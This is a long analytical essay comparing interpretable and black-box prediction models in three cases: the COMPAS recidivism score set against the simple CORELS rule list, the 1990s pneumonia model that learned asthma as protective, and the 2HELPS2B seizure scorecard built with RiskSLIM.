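Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Prosecutors charged 46% of them with a new crime within two years. The researchers counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of rearrest and tested COMPAS and CORELS on records that were not used to train CORELS. CORELS was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by almost two points between tests, so the half-point difference means little. Random forests and the other standard methods the researchers tried did no better.

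The two models seem to have been similarly accurate on this task, though neither was very accurate. Predicting no rearrest for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

The comparison turns ten levels of risk into a yes or no, which discards information that a judge might use, and it does not test calibration. It covers only one county, and CORELS was trained on that county's records, so the same three rules might do worse elsewhere. Rudin cites studies of other data in which simple models also matched complicated ones, but those studies tested different simple models.

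The outcome, a new charge, is also an imperfect measure of reoffending, because many offenders are never caught and police sometimes arrest innocent people. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, people who live there will have more prior offences on record and more new charges for the same behaviour. A model that learned this pattern would look accurate when tested on the same kind of records.

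Rudin and her co-authors do not recommend using the three-rule model, and they oppose basing decisions only on age and criminal history. They value the model because people can see what it computes and criticise it. The model also shows that COMPAS's long questionnaire and secret formula did not improve accuracy on this task. The comparison did not test COMPAS's other scores, including those that assess what help a person needs.

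### Errors on the form

Rudin's argument about typing errors depends on how many inputs a score uses. The table applies a 1% error rate per entry to scores with different numbers of inputs, assuming that errors are independent.

| Inputs | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 3 (the rule list) | 3% |
| 9 (the Public Safety Assessment, a published score) | 9% |
| 26 (the most that COMPAS's violence score uses) | 23% |
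| 130 (roughly the whole COMPAS questionnaire) | 73% |

The figure of 73% is correct for the whole form but too high for any score that uses only part of it. Many errors would also leave the final score unchanged. Errors can also occur with short, open scores. Angelino and colleagues note that officials have miscalculated the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a Californian case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple score, a court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

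Glenn Rodríguez's case, which Wexler described in Washington Monthly, shows how secrecy adds to the problem. Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. He had spent 26 years in prison in New York, the last decade without a disciplinary infraction, when the parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct."

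The staff member who assessed Rodríguez had answered yes to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. Rodríguez could see the answer on his form, but the formula was secret, so he could not tell whether it had affected his score. He asked other prisoners to show him their results. One had the same answers as Rodríguez except on question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 after his answer to that question was changed from yes to no.

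This evidence persuaded a prison official, who wrote in September that the answer should be changed, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez filed a formal complaint. In January 2017 he went before the board again with the same high score, and this time the board released him.

With a published formula, Rodríguez could have shown how much question 19 affected his score without finding prisoners with similar answers. He would still have needed someone authorized and willing to correct the form. It is also unclear how much the score influenced the board, since it reached opposite decisions with the same score. The disputed answer was also an opinion, so more careful typing would not have prevented the error.

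### The ProPublica dispute

The best-known criticism of COMPAS is *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that concluded that the score was biased against black people. Its evidence included a comparison of error rates in Broward County. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk, according to Dnews' summary in *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;*.

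The other part was a regression that predicted people's COMPAS scores from their race, age, sex and criminal history. Race had a large weight, so ProPublica concluded that being black raised a person's score even when the other factors were equal.

The regression was in effect a post-hoc explanation, a simple stand-in for a formula that ProPublica could not see. Rudin and colleagues argue that it was unfaithful to that formula. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. These points would lie on a straight line if the formula in Northpointe's guide were right, but they curved. The violence score fell by about 0.2 per year of age up to 22 and by only 0.025 per year after 48.

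ProPublica's regression assumed a different effect of age. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so an error in the age effect could look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race as an input. For the general score, their best model's typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

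Northpointe later replied that the formula in its guide was only an informal description. This suggests that the company's own account of its model was also unfaithful, and that outsiders could discover this only by reconstructing the formula.

Rudin and colleagues had to reconstruct COMPAS without any of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which they think are highly correlated with race. They accept that COMPAS might depend heavily on signs of poverty. Their results undermine ProPublica's regression but cannot establish what COMPAS computes, and only Northpointe could confirm their reconstruction.

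The difference in error rates does not depend on the regression. Testing alone was enough to find it, because anyone can count false alarms without knowing the formula. People disagree about what the difference means. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased. According to Humerick's *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020), Northpointe argued that the score predicted accurately regardless of race.

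Both sides can be right about the numbers. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score cannot be equally well calibrated for both and have equal false positive rates (also reported by Dnews). Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk are rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
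| Labelled high risk | 600 | 400 |
| Rearrested in total | 440 | 360 |
| Not rearrested | 560 | 640 |
| Not rearrested but labelled high risk | 240 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 25% |

A label corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in both groups, yet among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are far more likely to have been labelled high risk. Whether that is unfair is a moral question that publishing the formula would not settle.

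The three-rule model has similar racial gaps to COMPAS, although race is not one of its inputs. This is probably because it relies on age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data had 4.4 prior crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can find the gap by testing the model, and because they can read its rules, they can also debate whether the causes are acceptable.

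### Interpretability or disclosure

Most of the harm in these cases came from secrecy. If COMPAS is as simple as its guide suggests, publishing it, without replacing the model, would have let Rodríguez calculate the effect of question 19 and let Loomis see how his sex counted. It would also have made ProPublica's regression unnecessary.

Some of these problems may not even require full publication of the formula. Northpointe could have kept its formula secret but offered to recalculate any score with corrected answers, which would have shown Rodríguez what he needed to know. Courts can also order a company to show its formula to the defence under a duty of confidentiality. Wexler notes that STRmix, which sells DNA analysis software, already gives defendants access on such terms and reports doing well commercially.

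But disclosure would help much less if the model were too complicated to follow. A defendant with the code of a large neural network could correct an input and run it again, but would find it much harder to challenge how the network calculated the score. For example, it would be hard to argue that the network gave a factor too much weight, or counted the same misconduct twice, because there might be no single number that represents that factor. A judge would also struggle to tell how far to adjust the estimate for a new drug treatment programme.

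COMPAS is therefore a strong argument for disclosure but a weaker one for interpretability. The better evidence for interpretability is that complicated methods such as random forests were no more accurate than simple ones on the Broward data, so a court could, without losing measurable accuracy, have required a model that people could follow.

### COMPAS in 2025 and 2026

Agencies still use COMPAS. In 2025 California's corrections department told the state that it used no high-risk automated systems, although CalMatters (2025) pointed out that it used COMPAS. The state reversed this answer a year later, when the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed COMPAS among six high-risk systems in use. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prisons had used it for at least a decade.

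California's prisons now use COMPAS, which draws on a 74-question interview, mainly to choose rehabilitation programmes. They predict rearrest with the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, sex and criminal record. The inventory describes this simpler score as a "second opinion" that reduces the risk of relying on a single "black box".

However, the simpler score, the Static Risk Assessment, is no easier to contest. A counsellor who thinks a COMPAS result is wrong can override it. The prisons cannot change an automated Static Risk Assessment score, so a prisoner has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. Having a short list of inputs is of limited use if the prisoner cannot get them corrected. The highest score, 5, excludes a prisoner from some community re-entry programmes.

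COMPAS's influence on parole decisions is uncertain. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* cites a 2023 study of 168 hearing transcripts, in which most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores. In 2023, the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the secrecy of the New York parole board's version (Fordham Law News, *Times Union*).

Michigan planned to start testing a newer tool, which assigns prisoners to security levels, on December 1, 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement did not explain how officials had calculated this figure. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a simple published score would be as accurate.

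## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a group of American doctors and computer scientists faced a harder choice than the courts do with COMPAS, because their most accurate model for pneumonia was a neural network that nobody could interpret. They decided not to use it on patients after a more interpretable model rated people with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia. Supporters of interpretable models often cite this decision.

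### Choosing who can stay at home

The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is more comfortable and much cheaper than hospital care. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that uses a few key findings and that a physician could work out on paper. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among the patients labelled low risk.

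The researchers had two sets of patient records. The larger covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The smaller covered 2,287 patients from the early 1990s and included people treated at home.

The larger set contained only hospital patients, so it could not show who would have survived at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Sending patients home or to hospital at random would have provided the ideal data, but they ruled this out as unethical.

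### How much accuracy was at stake

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the best neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other dataset the gap was about 0.02. The team chose logistic regression even though it was less accurate, so Rudin's proposed mandate would not have required that choice.

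The larger gap probably has more to do with that particular regression than with interpretable models. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used the smaller set of records. "Dire outcomes" included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The table shows the AUCs of some of the 11 models on 686 test patients, after training on 1,200 and on 1,601 other patients.

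| Model | 1,200 training cases | 1,601 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| Rule learner | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.774 |

The regression got worse when it had more data, perhaps because of the way the researchers selected its 102 variables. The rule learner produced 35 rules, and its AUC was only 0.012 below the best network's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 79 of the test patients had a dire outcome, so the test could have missed a real difference. Still, a readable model seems to have been available at a much lower cost in accuracy than 0.09. (It was less readable than the three rules for rearrest, because several rules could apply to one patient and the model then weighed them against each other.)

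On the larger dataset, the 1997 study measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive. The rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million cases to show a reliable difference from logistic regression, depending on the model and the threshold. But with a target death rate of 1%, even half a percentage point would matter to patients, so these results do not show that the models were equally safe.

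### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

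The explanation rests on the doctors' judgement and may be incomplete. Asthma would also look protective in records of hospital patients if hospitals admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild. But if the doctors were right, sending asthmatics home because a model rated them low-risk would deprive them of the care that had lowered their risk.

Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have revealed the danger. The asthmatics among them had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted a low risk for them would have been correct.

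The 2005 study shows how such a test can mislead. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice would reduce admissions from 59% to 43% of patients and save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. Only five of the 394 test patients whom the network would have sent home had a dire outcome. But doctors had admitted 132 of the 394, and the researchers assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home. They acknowledge this and call their estimate preliminary.

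### The reason for rejecting the network

The team could have fixed how the network handled asthma. Caruana and colleagues mention retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabelling asthmatics in the data as if they had died. The team rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home.

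Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, as any accurate model of these records probably would. Its advantage was that the team could see the weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

The claim that nobody could tell what the network had learned seems too strong for a model with 46 inputs, each with a clear meaning. The team could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" for each test patient and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Repeating this for every input would probably have exposed other suspicious patterns, although it could miss some that depend on several inputs. But someone would have had to think of running these checks, whereas people found the asthma pattern in the rule learner's rules without looking for it.

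A trial might also have exposed the problem. The 1997 study proposed giving the model's predictions to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing patient outcomes. The 2005 study cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving clinicians a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

However, a trial of that size can miss harm to a small group. Suppose half of the 1,743 patients have doctors who use the model, and one in 20 of those patients, about 44 people, has asthma. If following the model doubled their risk of death from 5% to 10%, there would be about two extra deaths, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reading the model could reveal the danger before anyone died, if the reader recognised the pattern as suspicious.

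### An accurate model that doctors could read

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a newer type of generalized additive model. They used the same 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing as the original project. If p is the probability of death, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The left side is the **log-odds**, which expresses probability on a scale where contributions can be added. The baseline β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fⱼₖ covers a pair of inputs whose effects depend on each other. A plain GAM has only the single-input curves. Logistic regression is a plain GAM in which every curve is a straight line.

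The researchers first trained the single-input curves, using many small decision trees. They then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how much each pair helped explain the remaining errors, and kept ten. The final model had 56 terms, which a doctor can view as 46 graphs and ten heat maps.

Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained it on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823, using 3,956 inputs. The table gives the AUCs for both tasks.

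| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GAM with pairs was the most accurate for pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees for readmission. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but Caruana reports that the GAM was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. On these measures, the original team's dilemma had disappeared by 2015. The AUCs do not show whether the models were equally well calibrated.

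The readmission model is less interpretable because it has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody is likely to study them all. The researchers instead listed the terms that contributed most to each patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. A doctor can check such a list, but a dangerous term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed.

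The pneumonia model was small enough to read in full. It had learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk. Caruana later added heart disease to this list. The original rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, and Caruana believes that the network had learned these patterns without anyone knowing. This supports the team's worry about hidden problems. However, Caruana and colleagues only suspect that early and aggressive care explains the newer patterns, and say that these patterns need further investigation.

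The graphs also revealed oddities in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The hospitals' database had coded both normal and missing measurements as zero, and 91% of patients had that value.

### Editing the asthma term

An invented patient shows how an edit works. She is 40 years old and has asthma, and her hospital treats patients at home if their predicted risk of death is below 5%. The baseline of −2.20 corresponds to an average risk of about 10%. The contribution of −0.27 for patients under 50 comes from the published model, and the other contributions are made up.

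| Term | Original model | Asthma set to zero | Asthma raises risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 40 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Laboratory results | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Asthma | −0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Total log-odds | −3.12 | −2.77 | −2.42 |
| Risk of death | 4.2% | 5.9% | 8.2% |

The last row comes from the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). She would go home under the original model but be admitted under both edited versions. The edit is easy because changing one term leaves the others as they were.

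Choosing the new value is harder. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although the doctors believed untreated asthmatics were at greater risk. A positive value fits that belief, but the doctors cannot determine its size from hospital records, so they have to rely on other evidence or their own judgement.

Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model would be worse than editing the asthma term. Other inputs that often go with asthma, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, could take over part of its effect, and the model would have no asthma term to correct. Caruana therefore recommends keeping suspect inputs in the model and editing their terms.

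### London's reply

Alex London, who defends trusting black boxes based on their test results, argued in 2019 that this example does not show a need for interpretability. The network predicted the probability of death under standard medical care, so it correctly ranked asthmatics as lower risk. It looks biased only if one expects it to predict what would happen without that care. London adds that the same problem affects everyone in the data, because all the patients received some treatment that the records did not fully describe.

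On this view, the mistake would be to use the prediction for a decision that the data could not support. London recommends working out which judgements a dataset can support, testing the model on those, and using it only for them. The pneumonia network might help to find groups who still die too often under standard care, but it could not show whether more treatment would help them, because that is a question about causes.

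London is right about what the prediction meant, and Caruana largely agrees. An insurer estimating how many customers will die should use the model unedited, because asthmatics did die less often, but a hospital should not use the unedited model to decide whom to admit.

London's point also raises a problem for the edited model. If every patient's outcome reflects treatment, correcting the asthma term still leaves dozens of others that partly measure how well hospitals treated people. A doctor would notice that asthma appears protective, but might not notice if the model merely understated the danger of another disease. The edited model would therefore still need a trial before hospitals used it to decide whom to send home.

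London's suggestion that fuller data would solve the problem is less convincing. London says that with detailed treatment records, even a simple system would learn that asthmatics are at high risk without intensive care. But the records would have to include enough asthmatics who did not receive intensive care. If hospitals sent nearly all asthmatics there, few such records would exist, and researchers could not ethically create more by withholding care.

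London's rule does not make reading the model unnecessary either. The researchers already knew in general terms that their data did not match the decision. Ambrosino and colleagues stated in 1995 that hospital records could not show whether patients would be safe at home, but the project continued on the assumption that the difference was small for low-risk patients. The asthma rule pointed them to a specific group for whom that assumption was probably false. Careful thought about the data might have led them to the same group, but they found it by reading a model.

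### The limits of reading and editing

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors edit such curves on a screen, and used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They set the asthma term to zero. They also changed the age curve, which dropped so sharply after 100 that the oldest patients appeared as safe as people 30 years younger. Physicians feared that this would deprive very old people of care, so the team gave them the same predicted risk as slightly younger patients.

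The change in the age curve reduced accuracy by 0.0004. Among the 28 patients it affected, who were disproportionately women, it caused two more false alarms. The tool displays these effects so that editors can see which patients a change might harm.

However, editors cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether an edit is right. If asthmatics in the records died less often, removing that pattern should make the model slightly less accurate on those records, even if it makes the model safer for deciding whom to admit. A bad edit could also lower accuracy slightly. The editors have to rely on medical knowledge, and they may disagree.

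Wang and colleagues saw such disagreement among seven data scientists they asked to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". Another left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that anyone could add any relationship they wanted. The tool records every change, which makes edits easier to audit but does not settle who should approve them.

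The graphs can also be ambiguous. Caruana explains in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017) that a model with pairwise terms can divide an effect between the single-input curves and the pairs in different ways without changing its predictions, just as 10x can be written as 5x + 5x or as 100x − 90x. If part of the effect of asthma were in a pair such as asthma and age, setting the asthma curve to zero would leave that part in place. The training method reduces this problem by putting as much as possible into the single-input curves, but anyone editing the model still needs to check the pairs.

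Two additive models can also be about equally accurate but rank their inputs differently. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained explainable boosting machines to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose new training settings, penalizing those that made the model predict high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex fell from fourth to tenth in importance among the inputs, while the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928.

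In the second model, other inputs probably provided much of the same information as sex, so someone who read only that model might conclude that sex had little to do with income in these data. A pneumonia model could likewise have a harmless-looking asthma curve because the effect of intensive care appeared in the curve for chronic lung disease instead, so a reassuring graph is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

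A newer approach is to build medical knowledge into the model during training instead of editing it afterwards. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) deals with a similar problem in heart disease. People with high cholesterol often take statins, which lower their risk, so a model trained on their records can learn that high cholesterol is protective.

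The researchers simulated lowering patients' cholesterol in data from MESA, an American study of heart disease. Ordinary machine learning models predicted that this would increase risk for between 46% and 100% of patients, while the constrained model never predicted an increase. This check only requires changing an input and comparing the outputs, so it also works on black boxes. A similar check could have revealed the asthma pattern in the 1990s network.

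The study also shows that a simple correction can leave out a danger doctors know about. When the researchers required only that known risk factors not appear protective, the model gave them no effect in 63% to 85% of the fits. This resembles the physicians' decision to set asthma's effect to zero. When the researchers instead used published estimates of the size of each effect, the model rated all six established risk factors as harmful. It then predicted that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L would multiply risk by 0.865, close to the 0.86 that randomised trials had found for deaths from vascular disease.

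That solution depends on trial data. Researchers can randomly assign people to take statins, but they cannot ethically send asthmatics with severe pneumonia home to measure how many die.

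## A seizure scorecard used in intensive care

Hospitals now use the kind of model the pneumonia team wanted, one a physician can work out on paper, to decide how long to monitor a critically ill patient's brain activity. Rudin, her doctoral student Berk Ustun and a group of neurologists developed this score, called 2HELPS2B. Some of the neurologists later tested whether it was as accurate as a neural network.

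### Seizures that only a recording can show

Some unconscious or confused patients have seizures without visible convulsions. Staff can detect these only with an **electroencephalogram (EEG)**, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. In Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure*, the neurologist Brandon Westover, one of the score's developers, explains that seizures can damage the brain and worsen an existing injury.

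Continuous EEG monitoring for a day or more is more sensitive than the usual recording of 20 to 40 minutes, but it needs machines, technicians and specialists to read the results. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas hospital system with 12 EEG machines across three campuses. If a patient who is unlikely to have a seizure stays connected for two days, someone at higher risk may have to wait.

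### The six items

To use 2HELPS2B, a specialist reads the first hour of the EEG and adds up points for six findings. The name is a mnemonic for them.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| **2 H**ertz: a repeating pattern occurs more than twice a second (one common type does not count) | 1 |
| **E**pileptiform discharges: isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| **L**ateralized patterns: regularly repeating sharp waves or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent sharp waves on both sides | 1 |
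| **P**lus features: extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a lateralized pattern | 1 |
| **S**eizure: the patient has had one before, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |
| **2 B**rief rhythmic discharges: bursts of under 10 seconds that may be very short seizures | 2 |

The next table gives the predicted risk of a seizure for each total. The observed rates come from the patients on whom researchers developed the score (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017, *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*) and from new patients (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*).

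| Score | Predicted risk | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |

A hypothetical patient has bleeding in the brain, and his right arm twitched on the way to hospital. His EEG shows sharp waves on the left side, repeating once a second. He gets one point for the twitching and one for the lateralized pattern, and a score of 2 means a 27% risk of seizure. A brief rhythmic discharge on the EEG would add two points, raising his risk to 73%. If his doctor instead learned that he had only been shivering, she could subtract the point for twitching from the original score and see that his risk was 12%.

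### How RiskSLIM chooses the points

Aaron Struck, the neurologist who led the studies, says in Research Triangle's *Duke researchers help create machine learning scorecard for seizures that's saving lives* that the team "got stuck" when they tried traditional ways of building a points score. The usual way is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, introduced RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches directly for the best score with small whole-number points. It minimises

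average of log(1 + e^(−y × s)) over all patients + C × number of items

Here s is a patient's total, including a fixed starting value, and y is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. The first part is the **logistic loss**, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A patient who has a seizure adds 0.11 to the sum if the predicted risk was 90%, but 2.3 if it was 10%. On average, the loss is lowest when the model gives the true probability, so minimising it favours good calibration. The second part is a penalty for length, like the one CORELS applied to each rearrest rule.

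For 2HELPS2B, the researchers allowed at most six items, with points between −10 and 10. They also required the direction of each effect to agree with medical knowledge, so that an earlier seizure, for example, could not lower the risk. The published risks correspond to a starting value of −3:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

Like CORELS, RiskSLIM searches by branch and bound and can prove that its result is the best possible on the training data. Calculating the loss for thousands of patients at every step would be slow, so the algorithm approximates the curved loss from below with flat planes, which quickly give a lower limit on the loss for each group of candidate scores.

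Rounding a regression's weights to whole numbers can remove findings from the score or distort the predicted risks. Suppose a regression has a starting value of −2, a weight of 1.3 for one finding and weights of 0.4 for three others. Rounding turns 1.3 into 1 and each 0.4 into 0, so three findings disappear. To avoid this, an analyst might first multiply everything by about 3.8, which gives weights of 5, 2, 2 and 2 and a starting value of −8 after rounding. But the predicted risk then falls from 33% to 5% for a patient with only the first finding, and rises from 62% to 95% for a patient with all four. These risks are badly wrong, but the AUC may hardly change because the two patients are still in the right order.

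The two methods also had similar AUCs but different calibration on the seizure data. Under the same limits, a rounded regression had an AUC of 0.821 and an average calibration error of 8.9%, while RiskSLIM's score had an AUC of 0.819 and an error of 2.7%. Rescaling the predicted risks afterwards would easily close part of that gap. Ustun and Rudin found on other data that rescaling helps but cannot restore lost findings or fix a score whose higher totals sometimes go with lower observed risk.

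### The comparison with a neural network

The 2017 study used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three American hospitals. About one recording in eight contained a seizure. The scorecard's AUC of 0.819 and calibration error of 2.7% come from cross-validation. A regression with unrounded coefficients and no limit on the number of variables did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%. However, it used 21 variables, and clinicians could not have added up the score by hand at the bedside.

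Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues ran the more direct test in *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients* (2019). They trained a neural network, a regression and RiskSLIM on 4,629 recordings and tested them on another 3,087. RiskSLIM selected the same six items and assigned them the same points as before. "Low-risk" in the table means a predicted risk below 5%.

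| | Neural network | Regression | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Average calibration error | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Patients labelled low-risk | 38% | 31% | 43% |
| Low-risk patients without a seizure | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The score's AUC was slightly lower than the other two, a statistically significant difference, but the differences in calibration were not significant. Struck and colleagues recommend the score partly because it labelled the most patients low-risk, about 1,330 compared with about 1,170 for the network. This seems a weak reason to think it predicts better, because a score of 0 corresponds to a risk of 4.7%, just under the cut-off. Doctors could raise the network's cut-off until it labelled as many patients low-risk as the score did, 43%, and the study does not show how many seizures they would then miss.

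The three models were similar enough in accuracy that the choice between them could reasonably depend on other things. But they all used the same kind of information, about 40 variables such as the patient's diagnosis and the patterns a specialist had found in the EEG, and the network had no access to the raw recording. So the comparison shows that a complicated method adds little once a specialist has described the recording. A network that analyzed the recording itself might detect signs that the standard descriptions leave out. The researchers also expect any large improvement to require new inputs, possibly including automated EEG analysis.

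Making a score even simpler can reduce its accuracy further. The neurologists asked Ustun and Rudin for a version with at most four items so that it would be quicker to check. The best one had an AUC of 0.801, compared with about 0.845 for an unrestricted regression. A fifth item would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but the neurologists decided this was not worth the extra reading time.

RiskSLIM had proved its four-item score optimal on the training data, so the researchers knew that the loss in performance came from their own restrictions. An ordinary regression limited to four variables had an AUC of only 0.742, even with unrounded coefficients.

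### Monitoring for 1, 12 or 24 hours

The 2020 study tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres, five in the United States and one in Belgium. The calibration error was 4.0%, below the 5% limit the researchers had set beforehand, and the AUC was 0.804. The score did almost as well as in the original data.

They then calculated the score from the first hour alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. For about two-thirds of the patients, they knew when the first seizure began and could work out how long monitoring had to continue before the remaining risk fell below 5%.

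| Score after one hour | Share of patients | Risk of a seizure | Recommended monitoring | Chance of missing a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 21% | 26.6% | At least 24 hours | 3.1% |

The man with the twitching arm would need at least 24 hours of monitoring. These times depend on how much risk doctors will accept. To get the risk below 2%, they would have to monitor the three groups for about 3, 29 and 30 hours.

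These times came from following patients, and nobody could have found them by reading the score. This supports the view that even a transparent model needs testing. The testing was limited, however, because the study excluded patients monitored after cardiac arrest and made no predictions beyond 72 hours. It also covered only people whose doctors had already ordered monitoring, who may differ from other critically ill patients.

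### Results in practice

In January 2025, the Texas hospitals added a template to their EEG reports that gave the score, the risk and the recommended monitoring time. Valaparla and colleagues report that monitoring time for low-risk patients fell by 22.5%, which matches the drop from 28 hours in December to 21.7 in February. The average for the four months after the template was added was about 16% lower than the average for the two months before.

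Doctors also kept monitoring patients for much longer than recommended for their scores. After the change, they monitored patients with a score of 0 for 16.4 hours on average, down from 22.4, although the recommendation was one hour.

The study is weaker evidence on safety. None of the low-risk patients had a seizure during monitoring, but the researchers had excluded every patient who did, all of whom had scores above 2. The researchers also counted a score of 2 as low risk, while the 2020 study counted it as high risk. Medical records showed no visible seizures after monitoring stopped, but once the electrodes were off, nobody could have detected seizures that had no visible signs.

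The University of North Carolina also began using the score. Clio Rubinos, who oversaw the study there, reports in VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score* (2025) that low-risk patients needed fewer hours of monitoring and that doctors detected seizures as well as before.

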